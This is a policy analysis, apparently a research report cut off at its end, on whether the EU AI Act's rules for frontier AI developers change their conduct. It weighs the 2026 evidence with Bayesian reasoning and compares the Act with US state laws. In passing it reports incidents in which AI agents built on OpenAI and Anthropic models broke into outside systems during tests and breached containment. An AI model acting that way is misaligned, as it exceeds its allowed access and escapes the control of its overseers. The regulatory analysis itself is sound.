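# Evidence by 2026 and 2027 that would show whether EU AI rules bind frontier developers

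## What the EU rules require of frontier developers, and from when

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of its articles cover AI systems, which are finished products such as a program that ranks job applicants. Chapter V covers the models underlying those products. These models are large, adaptable programs that a company trains and then sells access to or builds into its own services. Chapter V also contains the Act's duties for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable of these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the providers of the models covered by Chapter V, while national authorities supervise most other AI systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models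 under the microscope*.

The AI Office began enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, called enforcement an important step towards AI that people can trust. Antonija Vojnović, a compliance manager at the company Span, told Help Net Security in May that she was not convinced the Act would bring major change. In effect, they disagree about whether the rules bind. A rule binds a developer only if the company acts differently from how it would have acted without the rule. A legally compulsory rule can fail to bind, for instance if it requires what the company was doing anyway.

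### Which models the rules cover

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different products. The definition, given in the notes to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

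Generality is hard to measure, so the European Commission uses the amount of computation in training as a proxy. According to its summary page, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication). The test comes from the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). These guidelines are not binding, but they set out how the Commission interprets the Act and will guide its enforcement, according to the Commission text in Sorbonne University's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

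The Act classes some models in this large group as general-purpose models with systemic risk. Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to a model's "high-impact capabilities" and to significant effects on the EU market, whether from the model's reach or from harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Help Net Security reported that the Commission's list of such harms includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

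Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the marker for general-purpose models. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations in a training run at about six times the number of the model's parameters (its adjustable numerical values) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. By that estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁴, operations, which is just under the threshold. Training the same model on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which exceeds it.

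A company whose model crosses the threshold can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses none, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

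A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the test or learning that a model will meet it, under the text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*. A developer that plans a very large training run may therefore have to give notice before the run ends. Article 51 lets the Commission amend the threshold as technology changes, and the Commission describes it as under review. A higher threshold would exempt smaller developers first and frontier companies last, if at all.

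The duties apply once a developer places a model on the market, which means first making it available in the EU, even if the developer is based elsewhere, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A provider that builds its model into its own product, such as a chatbot, and makes that product available has also placed the model on the market, according to the Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). There is an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to any product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but it does not apply to models with systemic risk.

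### Duties of every provider

Article 53(1), as given on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, places four duties on all providers of general-purpose models. A provider must write technical documentation covering how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, keep it up to date, and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. It must give separate documents to companies that want to build the model into their own systems, so that those companies understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect rights holders' decisions to reserve their works. It must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

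Of these four, only the training summary has to be public. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that it was publishing such summaries to comply with the Act. The technical documentation goes to the authorities, who must keep it confidential, including any trade secrets. The public therefore can't see whether a company wrote far better documentation because of Article 53 or merely filed what it already had.

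Article 53 also requires providers to cooperate with the Commission and national authorities. It exempts providers of free and open-source models from both documentation duties if they publish the model's parameters, architecture and information on its use. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so a frontier developer cannot avoid these duties by publishing its model's parameters.

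### Added duties for systemic risk

Article 55, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds four more duties for the providers of models with systemic risk.

- *Evaluation.* The provider must test the model by standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave, and the provider must document it.
- *Assessment and mitigation.* It must assess and reduce possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they arise from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it.
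- *Incident reporting.* It must track and document serious incidents, meaning events that cause grave harm of the kinds listed in the Act, and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", together with possible remedies.
- *Cybersecurity.* It must protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on to an "adequate" level.

Article 55 is broadly worded. It does not require a company to obtain permission before releasing a model, and it sets no level of danger above which a model must stay off the market. What counts as state-of-the-art testing or adequate security depends on practice in an industry where the regulated companies do much of the research. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (2026), Maria Federica Martino Lena argues that a developer decides what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing,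 and that the law does not compel it to disclose these as decisions. Her criticism is persuasive if Article 55 is read on its own. A developer that already tests its models and guards its servers could read the article as a description of its existing work. How much more it has to do depends on how the AI Office interprets the general terms, which it does mainly through a voluntary instrument.

### The Code of Practice and who has signed it

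The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, turns the duties into concrete practices. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, and no company has to sign it, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) noted. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that it is an adequate way for providers to show they comply with the Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

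The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters correspond to Article 53 and are meant for any provider. The Safety and Security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and concerns only the few companies whose models carry systemic risk. Signatories to that chapter maintain a Safety and Security Framework and give the AI Office a Model Report on each such model.

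Signing the Code changes how a company proves compliance but doesn't change its duties. Articles 53 and 55 let a provider "rely on" a code of practice until there is a harmonised standard (a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request). Only such a standard creates a legal presumption that the provider conforms. A company that neither signs the Code nor follows a standard must still show the Commission that it meets its duties by "alternative adequate means".

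Developers still have reasons to sign the Code. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. When the Commission endorsed the Code, Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. He also reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. At least one large American company refused, which counts against that accusation in its strong form.

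Meta announced on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began, that it would not sign the EU AI Act Code of Practice, and it would have to find its own way to comply, according to MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025). It cited "legal uncertainties", as quoted in ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act*. In September 2026, Meta was still not on the European Commission's list of signatories, and neither were the large Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek. The list had 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

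| Developer | Transparency | Copyright | Safety and Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI | signed | signed | signed |
| xAI | not signed | not signed | signed |
| Meta | not signed | not signed | not signed |

In July 2026 Meta signed a different code, on labelling AI-generated content, and headlines make the two easy to confuse. PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days* (2026) is about the labelling code. That code supports Article 50 of the Act, which covers chatbots, deepfakes and machine-readable marks, and does not address how Meta handles systemic risk.

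### The three dates

Articles 53 and 55 have applied since 2 August 2025 to any provider that places a new general-purpose model on the EU market. For the next twelve months the duties were compulsory, but the Commission could not yet enforce them. The AI Office spent that year receiving information from providers and discussing with them how they assess and limit systemic risk, in what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues. The European Commission describes this period in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If a developer changed its practices during that year, it was not because of the threat of an immediate fine, though it might have been to avoid a later one.

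The powers themselves arrived on 2 August 2026. Under Articles 91 to 93 and the Act's rules on penalties, the Commission can now:

- demand documents and information from a provider;
- evaluate a model itself, and request access to it for that purpose;
- require corrective measures, from better risk mitigation to restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model;
- fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

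The AI Office still prefers dialogue and reserves these powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. The Omnibus, the package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change this timetable. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), written in November, still gives August 2025 as the start of the model duties and August 2026 as the start of the power to fine.

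The third date is 2 August 2027, the deadline for providers of general-purpose models already on the market before 2 August 2025 to comply, according to EUbusiness. According to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*, these providers have until August 2027 to publish a summary of their training content, while providers of models new to the EU market since August 2025 must publish one immediately.

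### How few frontier models the 2027 date covers

Release dates show that the gap in the law created by the extra two years is smaller than it first appears. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, both early enough to qualify for the transition. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the cutoff.

The leading models of autumn 2026 all came more than a year after the cutoff. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, as 9to5Google reported in *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026). If a model reaches the EU later than other markets,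 its EU date is later still. On release dates alone, the transition covers none of these three models, and it mainly matters for older models still on sale.

The Commission treats a model as the same model from its first large pre-training run (the long initial stage in which it learns from bulk data) through all later development and use, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. A company might therefore argue that a recent release is only a further version of a model it sold before August 2025, if both came from the same pre-training run. Outsiders would find this hard to check, since developers seldom disclose which run produced which product. The argument becomes less plausible with each new generation that a developer trains from scratch, and it can't be used to delay compliance after 2 August 2027.

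## How to tell whether a rule changes a developer's behaviour

A developer that already runs the tests a new law requires will comply from the first day, but the law binds it only if it would otherwise have stopped testing or tested less. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that governments comply with most of their treaties partly because many treaties ask for little beyond what they would have done anyway. A high compliance rate is therefore little evidence of how much a rule has changed behaviour.

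Nobody can observe what OpenAI or Google would have done without the AI Act, so analysts have to estimate it from their earlier practice, their announced plans, their conduct in countries without similar rules, or the conduct of similar companies that the Act doesn't cover. Earlier practice is a poor guide because the industry's products change within months. Similar companies outside the Act's reach are hard to find because nearly every frontier developer sells in the EU.

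Researchers studying regulation often combine two of these comparisons in a method called difference-in-differences. They measure the change in a group that a new rule covers and subtract the change in a group that it does not cover. If covered developers went from four weeks of testing before release to ten, and uncovered developers went from three weeks to six, the researchers would attribute three of the six added weeks to the rule. The world has perhaps a dozen frontier developers, so one company's decision could swing the result, and judgments about the AI Act will have to rest mostly on single cases.

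### Paperwork, changed practice and reversed choices

Compliance documents, such as a Safety and Security Framework, a Model Report or a public summary of training content, are the weakest evidence that a rule changes a developer's behaviour. Writing a document only because the EU requires it is technically a change in behaviour, but it costs little compared with training a model, and the document may describe work the company would have done anyway. Such documents are still some evidence, because a company that must report a test's results has to run the test.

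A rule changes practice when it leads engineers to do something they would not otherwise have done, such as running a new kind of test, giving outside evaluators longer access, or putting stricter controls around the model's weights. Such a change is better evidence than a document, but outsiders mostly learn of it from the developer's own reports, which may not describe the earlier practice well enough to allow a comparison.

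The strongest evidence is a company changing its plans in a way that loses revenue, such as delaying a release, adding a safeguard that drives some users away, or withdrawing a model. Few companies would give up weeks of revenue merely to look compliant, so such a change shows that the company was under real pressure, but not where the pressure came from. A failed internal test, a shortage of computing power or a different regulator could cause the same delay.

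Companies often say which law they wrote a document to comply with, as OpenAI did with its training summaries, but they seldom fully explain why they postponed a product. The evidence easiest to trace to the AI Act therefore tends to show the least change in conduct. If the AI Office published an order and a company then withdrew a model it had meant to keep selling, the withdrawal would be both traceable to the Act and costly to the company, but such cases would be rare.

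### The update rule

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an observation should move a belief. In its simplest form,

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 40% belief has odds of 0.40 / 0.60, or 0.67. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the rules bind, divided by its probability if they do not. A ratio of 1 leaves the belief unchanged. An observation that was almost certain in either case has a ratio close to 1, even if it gets a lot of press coverage.

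The probabilities in this example are assumed, to show the method. The rules count as binding here if, by 31 December 2027, they have changed the testing, safeguards or releases of at least one frontier developer. Paperwork alone does not count. The reader starts with a 40% probability that the rules bind, and each row starts again from 40%.

| Observation | Probability if the rules bind (assumed) | Probability if they do not (assumed) | Likelihood ratio | Belief after, from 40% |
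|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Office sends a request for information | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 44% |
| A corrective measure changes a developer's practice | 30% | 3% | 10 | 87% |
| No such corrective measure by the end of 2027 | 70% | 97% | 0.72 | 32% |

For the information request, the new odds are 0.67 × 1.19, or 0.79, which is a probability of 44%. The change is small because sending a request takes the AI Office little effort, and it asks the company only for documents or answers. The office would very probably send some requests even if its rules changed nothing. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first requests in late August 2026.

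For the corrective measure, the odds rise to 6.7 and the belief to 87%. The 3% in that row covers the possibility that the developer had already planned the change when the Commission ordered it. The result depends heavily on that figure. At 10%, the ratio falls to 3 and the belief reaches only 67%, while at 1% the belief reaches 95%. A sceptic and a supporter of the Act could therefore agree on every fact about a corrective measure and still reach very different beliefs, if they disagree about what the company would have done without it.

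### Company policies, incidents and private pressure

Developers had their own safety policies before the EU duties began. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework later that year, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. Each policy linked dangerous capabilities to tests and safeguards. A developer that runs such tests in 2027 may only be following its own policy. Better evidence of outside influence would be a step the policy did not require, or one the company kept after loosening the policy.

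The incidents of 2026 are harder to rule out as an alternative explanation because of their timing. In July an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. This happened only days before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Any comparison of developers' conduct before and after that date therefore mixes the effect of the new powers with the effect of the break-in.

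The break-in and the AI Act should affect companies' behaviour in somewhat different ways. A company reacting to the break-in would work first on containing its agents and on cyber risks, and OpenAI would have the most reason to act. The AI Act applies to every provider, and its duties extend to matters unrelated to runaway agents, such as copyright. The two causes can also work together. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. If one of them then tightens its controls, the incident and the regulator will both have contributed.

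A bank may demand a security audit before it buys access to a model, and an insurer may charge more to cover a developer that cannot document its tests. These demands start at different times and seldom become public, so outsiders can rarely rule them out as the cause of a change in a developer's behaviour. They could plausibly explain better protection for customers' data, but are less likely to explain tests of whether a model can help with weapons, at least where the likely victims have no contract with the developer. However, an insurer that covers claims by third parties would care about those tests too.

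In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary federal review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). If a developer held back a model for that review, its European release might also be late for reasons unrelated to the AI Act.

### US state laws with similar duties

Three American states have passed laws that resemble the AI Act's rules for the most capable models. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists transparency reports, risk assessments, governance frameworks and incident reporting among the duties that the California and New York laws commonly share with parts of the AI Act.

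California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. False or misleading statements about these matters are unlawful unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

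A developer that follows its own published framework in 2026 may do so from conviction or because California's SB 53 now requires it. The law also accepts a system card (the report many developers already publish with a new model) as the transparency report it requires. A developer may therefore meet much of SB 53 by publishing what it published before, so whether the rule binds is a question for California as well as the EU.

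New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment brought the act closer to California's law and defined large developers by revenue instead of computing power. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act, and the attorney general can also enforce parts of it, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

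Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It is the first of the three to require an annual independent audit of a developer's compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From January 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement with the state before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model there. The duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start a year later.

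| | EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 |
| Computation in training | over 10²⁵ operations | over 10²⁶ | over 10²⁶ | over 10²⁶ |
| Incident reports | without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
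| Annual independent audit | not in Article 55 | no | no | yes |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

All three states shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state figures come from Latham & Watkins' comparison, which also lists the annual revenue threshold for a large developer as $500 million in each state.

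US state disclosure rules also have effects outside their own state, because anyone can read a safety report that California requires. DLA Piper (2026) expects such rules to have national effects for this reason. A developer that publishes a new safety report may therefore be complying with a state rule rather than an EU one.

The overlap also complicates the definition of "bind". Suppose the EU and California each require the same test, and either law alone would be enough to make a company run it. Repealing only one law would not change the company's behaviour, so on a strict comparison neither binds, even though the company would drop the test if both were repealed. On this comparison, the AI Act's effect is only what it adds to the other pressures. The Act could therefore begin to bind without any change to its text if the American laws stopped applying.

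Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported at the end of November that federal attempts to override state AI laws had come from executive actions, not from a statute. A bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reports. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, is reworking it so that it would override only weaker state laws. California published proposals for further safety legislation on 18 November (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). American pressure on developers will more likely grow than shrink in 2027, so changes in their conduct will become harder to credit to the EU.

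### Observations that would single out the EU rule

The AI Act covers some harms that the state laws don't, which can help show which law changed a developer's behaviour. The state laws concern catastrophic risk, which Latham & Watkins describe as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Help Net Security reported that the Commission's list of systemic risks also includes harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. If a developer that had never tested its models for harmful manipulation started doing so after August 2025, the AI Act would be a more likely cause than SB 53.

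The difference in computing thresholds also helps separate the effect of EU rules from that of American law. The EU presumes that a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, but the model is below the threshold in all three states. Extra testing of such a model would be hard to attribute to American law. This comparison works best for a developer's second-tier models, since its largest ones probably exceed both thresholds.

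Training-data summaries are less useful for showing that EU rules changed a developer's behaviour, because a Californian law, AB 2013, also requires developers to post a high-level summary of the data they trained on. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released or substantially modified since the start of 2022, according to Mondaq's *California's GenAI Data Training Compliance Law AB 2013*. xAI sued over the law in December 2025, arguing that it forces companies to disclose proprietary datasets. If xAI published a detailed summary for the EU while still challenging the Californian law in court, that law would be an unlikely explanation for the summary.

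The date of a change may not show which law caused it, because companies prepare for laws before they take effect. The EU duties began five months before SB 53 took effect, but California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, so lawyers in San Francisco were preparing for both laws that autumn. A change in those months could be a response to either. The Illinois audits will make causes similarly hard to separate in 2027. The audit duty begins in 2028, but Latham & Watkins advise developers to start looking for auditors now. The AI Office's first requests also asked about independent external evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A developer that signs a contract with an outside evaluator in 2027 could therefore be responding to Illinois or to the AI Office.

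If a company behaves differently in the EU than elsewhere, and no other European law explains the difference, that is stronger evidence that the rule changed its behaviour. So is a company correcting a fault after a Commission decision identifies it. A company's own explanation deserves some weight, but it has reason to credit the law when it wants the regulator's goodwill and to blame the law when a product is late.

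### A threat that works leaves little enforcement to see

If developers fear the AI Office enough to comply in advance, the Commission will have little to correct. Counting only fines and orders would then wrongly suggest that the rules have no effect.

In the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the standard account of deterrence, someone deciding whether to break a rule weighs the gain against the size of the penalty and the chance of receiving it. For a risk-neutral company, the threat is roughly the fine multiplied by its probability. A developer with worldwide turnover of $20 billion faces a fine of up to $600 million under the AI Act. Even a 1% chance of the full fine is an expected cost of $6 million, twice the highest fine for a repeated violation in Illinois. On fines alone, the AI Act could therefore be a stronger threat than the Illinois law even if the Commission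 almost never imposed a fine.

Developers may not believe there is even a small chance of a penalty. The Commission's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. But the Commission has been willing to fine a large American company under the Digital Markets Act, a separate EU law on competition. Soares reports that it announced an €890 million fine on Google, and that President Trump replied that the EU would pay "a very big price". Developers may see this as proof of the Commission's resolve or as a reason for it to be more careful next time. The researchers and civil-society groups who wrote to the Commission before 2 August argued that the regime's credibility depends on using penalties where they are appropriate.

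Research on environmental law shows that compliance doesn't always need frequent penalties. In *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988), Winston Harrington tried to explain why American firms seemed to comply with pollution rules most of the time, although inspections were infrequent and fines rare. He showed that an agency can get more compliance from a limited budget by watching past violators more closely, since firms then want to stay out of that group. The AI Office could do the same with the few developers it supervises. But methods for testing AI models are much less settled than those for measuring smoke from a chimney, and a developer may not know what the AI Office would count as a violation.

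The update rule can take quiet deterrence into account. The 30% chance of a corrective measure in the earlier example is an average over different ways the rules might bind. Suppose that, if the rules bind, there is a two-in-three chance that the threat alone is enough and a one-in-three chance that developers yield only to force. Suppose also that a corrective measure appears in 10% of the first cases and 70% of the second, which again averages 30%. If no measure appears by the end of 2027, the probability that the rules bind falls from 40% to 32%, but the probability that the threat alone is enough, given that they bind, rises from 67% to 86%.

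If no corrective measure appears, the belief that the rules bind should fall somewhat, and attention should turn to developers' practice. If a measure would count in favour of that belief, its absence has to count against it, at least a little. In the example, there is a 13.8% chance that a measure appears and raises the belief to 87%, and an 86.2% chance that none appears and the belief drops to 32%. The average of the two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is the original 40%. The claim that the rules bind becomes impossible to test if fines are treated as proof that the Act works and the absence of fines as proof that everyone fears it.

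### Signs with a common cause

The update rule allows multiplying the ratios of several observations only if the observations are independent. This means that, for someone who already knew whether the rules bind, seeing one observation would not make the others more likely. Observations about the AI Act will often fail this condition.

Suppose that after the Hugging Face break-in a developer adds a safeguard, delays a model, publishes a longer safety report and gives outside testers more time. The break-in could have prompted all four steps with or without the AI Act, so once an observer knows about the first, the other three may add almost no evidence. If the four steps together have a likelihood ratio of 2, they raise a 40% belief to 57%. An observer who treated the steps as independent and gave each a ratio of 2 would multiply them to get 16, which would raise the same belief to 91%.

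The correct ratio for a later sign is its probability if the rules bind divided by its probability if they do not, with both probabilities taking the earlier signs as known. For example, once the AI Office has sent a request for information, it will probably ask follow-up questions about gaps in the answers whether or not the rules bind. If the chance of such questions is 90% when the rules bind and 85% when they do not (both figures are assumed), the ratio is 1.06, and the estimated probability that the rules bind rises from 44% to 46%.

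The number of companies involved can be misleading in the same way. The AI Office sent one set of its first requests to more than 30 companies, but it probably made a single decision about whom to ask, so the requests count as far fewer than 30 observations. If 30 companies separately changed how they test their models, that would be much stronger evidence, unless a shared incident or an American deadline had prompted them all.

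## The AI Office's requests for information

The AI Office first used its new powers to send companies questions. How much these questions count as evidence depends on what the AI Office asks, whether a company has to answer, and what the company does afterwards.

### What Article 91 lets the Commission demand

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 already oblige the provider of a general-purpose AI model to keep. The Commission can also demand any additional information it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. This second power matters more for frontier developers, because it can require a company to find out things that no existing document records, such as how often its agents have left a test environment.

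The information the AI Office requests must be necessary for assessing compliance, so a company could refuse a question about conduct that the Act doesn't cover. OpenAI and Anthropic might refuse questions about incidents in testing on that ground, since lawyers disagree about how much the Act covers (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information the Commission wants, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the company first. The Act's scientific panel can prompt a request if it shows that it needs the information for its work. A company's lawyers may send the answer, but the company remains fully responsible for it.

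Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for ignoring a request or answering it badly. The maximum is the same as for breaching the Act's main duties. To impose the fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* gives a lower maximum fine for failing to comply with a request, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but Article 101 contradicts this. Mondaq lists those amounts as the maximum for a different offence, in which the provider of an AI system misleads a national authority or a certification body. This may explain the discrepancy.

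*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the Commission five years from an offence to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts that period, up to a limit that is normally ten years. The Commission can extend the deadline for answering a request if the company asks in time and gives good reasons, so a company that answers late may not be defying the Commission.

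### Whether a "simple" request compels a reply

The first letters were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. That label has legal significance in another part of the AI Act's enforcement system. For AI systems it supervises under Article 75(1), the AI Office can send either a simple request or a more formal request by decision, according to Mondaq. A company may ignore a simple request, but it risks a fine if it replies and the reply is incorrect or misleading. If the August letters were simple requests in this sense, a company could lawfully have ignored them.

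Article 91, which covers models, has no such division. The provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply. The Commission's procedural rules mention a decision when the Commission wants access to a model for testing, but not when it wants written answers. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Henna Virkkunen also said before the powers began that requests for information would "become mandatory" from August 2026.

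Article 91 is almost certainly the legal basis for the letters, because they went to providers of general-purpose models and concerned those providers' duties under Articles 53 and 55. If so, the companies had to reply, even though the title called the requests "simple". A company fined for not replying could still argue that it was not negligent because the word "simple" had misled it. This argument is unlikely to come up over the August letters, because Virkkunen said in November that every company had answered.

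### The letters of August 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission about the summer's incidents, in which their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, before it had the power to compel an explanation. Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had briefed it before announcing the incidents publicly, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. One official added that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up more formally.

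Mätzler and *AI Round-Up* (Wright, 2026) both date the first letters to 24 August. Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that the Commission had sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

The later date probably comes from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published on the weekend of 29 and 30 August. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP report, mentions the post and says that the Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September. The confirmation shows only that the letters had gone out by then. The exact date of 24 August depends on Mätzler and Wright, and it is consistent with the other evidence.

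The AI Office asked about two subjects. It questioned leading developers about security, and Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) summarises an interview in which Virkkunen described the questions to the news site Euractiv. The AI Office wanted to know:

- how a developer protects its models and the infrastructure they run on, including against theft by people or by other AI systems;
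- what access it gives to external evaluators;
- what it does with the evaluators' safety recommendations;
- how it monitors the use of a model after release.

Wright, citing reports, also lists questions about safeguards against unsanctioned actions by a model and what a developer does when a model breaches containment.

The other requests concerned copyright. According to Mondaq, they went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training content nor taken part in informal compliance dialogues with the AI Office. The companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright law and provide the missing summaries.

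The number of recipients is less certain than the subjects of the requests. AFP gives "more than 30" as the total for all the requests, while Mondaq and Nemko Digital give that figure for the copyright requests alone. Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions under Article 55, which would be consistent with a single large mailing that included extra questions for the biggest developers.

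The Commission named no recipients. Wright reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among them. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had left out some providers because it had been in close dialogue with them in recent months. In November she said that all the main AI companies had received a request focused on safety. Both statements could be true if the Commission left providers out of only the copyright questions. Receiving a request did not mean that a company was under suspicion, and those that received none may already have been talking to the AI Office.

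The Commission began enforcing the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, in much the same way. In January 2024 it sent requests for information under that law to 17 companies at once, according to The Star's *EU sends information request to 17 tech firms including Amazon, Apple, Meta* (2024). This supports the earlier assumption that a request is 80% likely even if the AI Act's rules do not bind.

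### The October reports and the November questions

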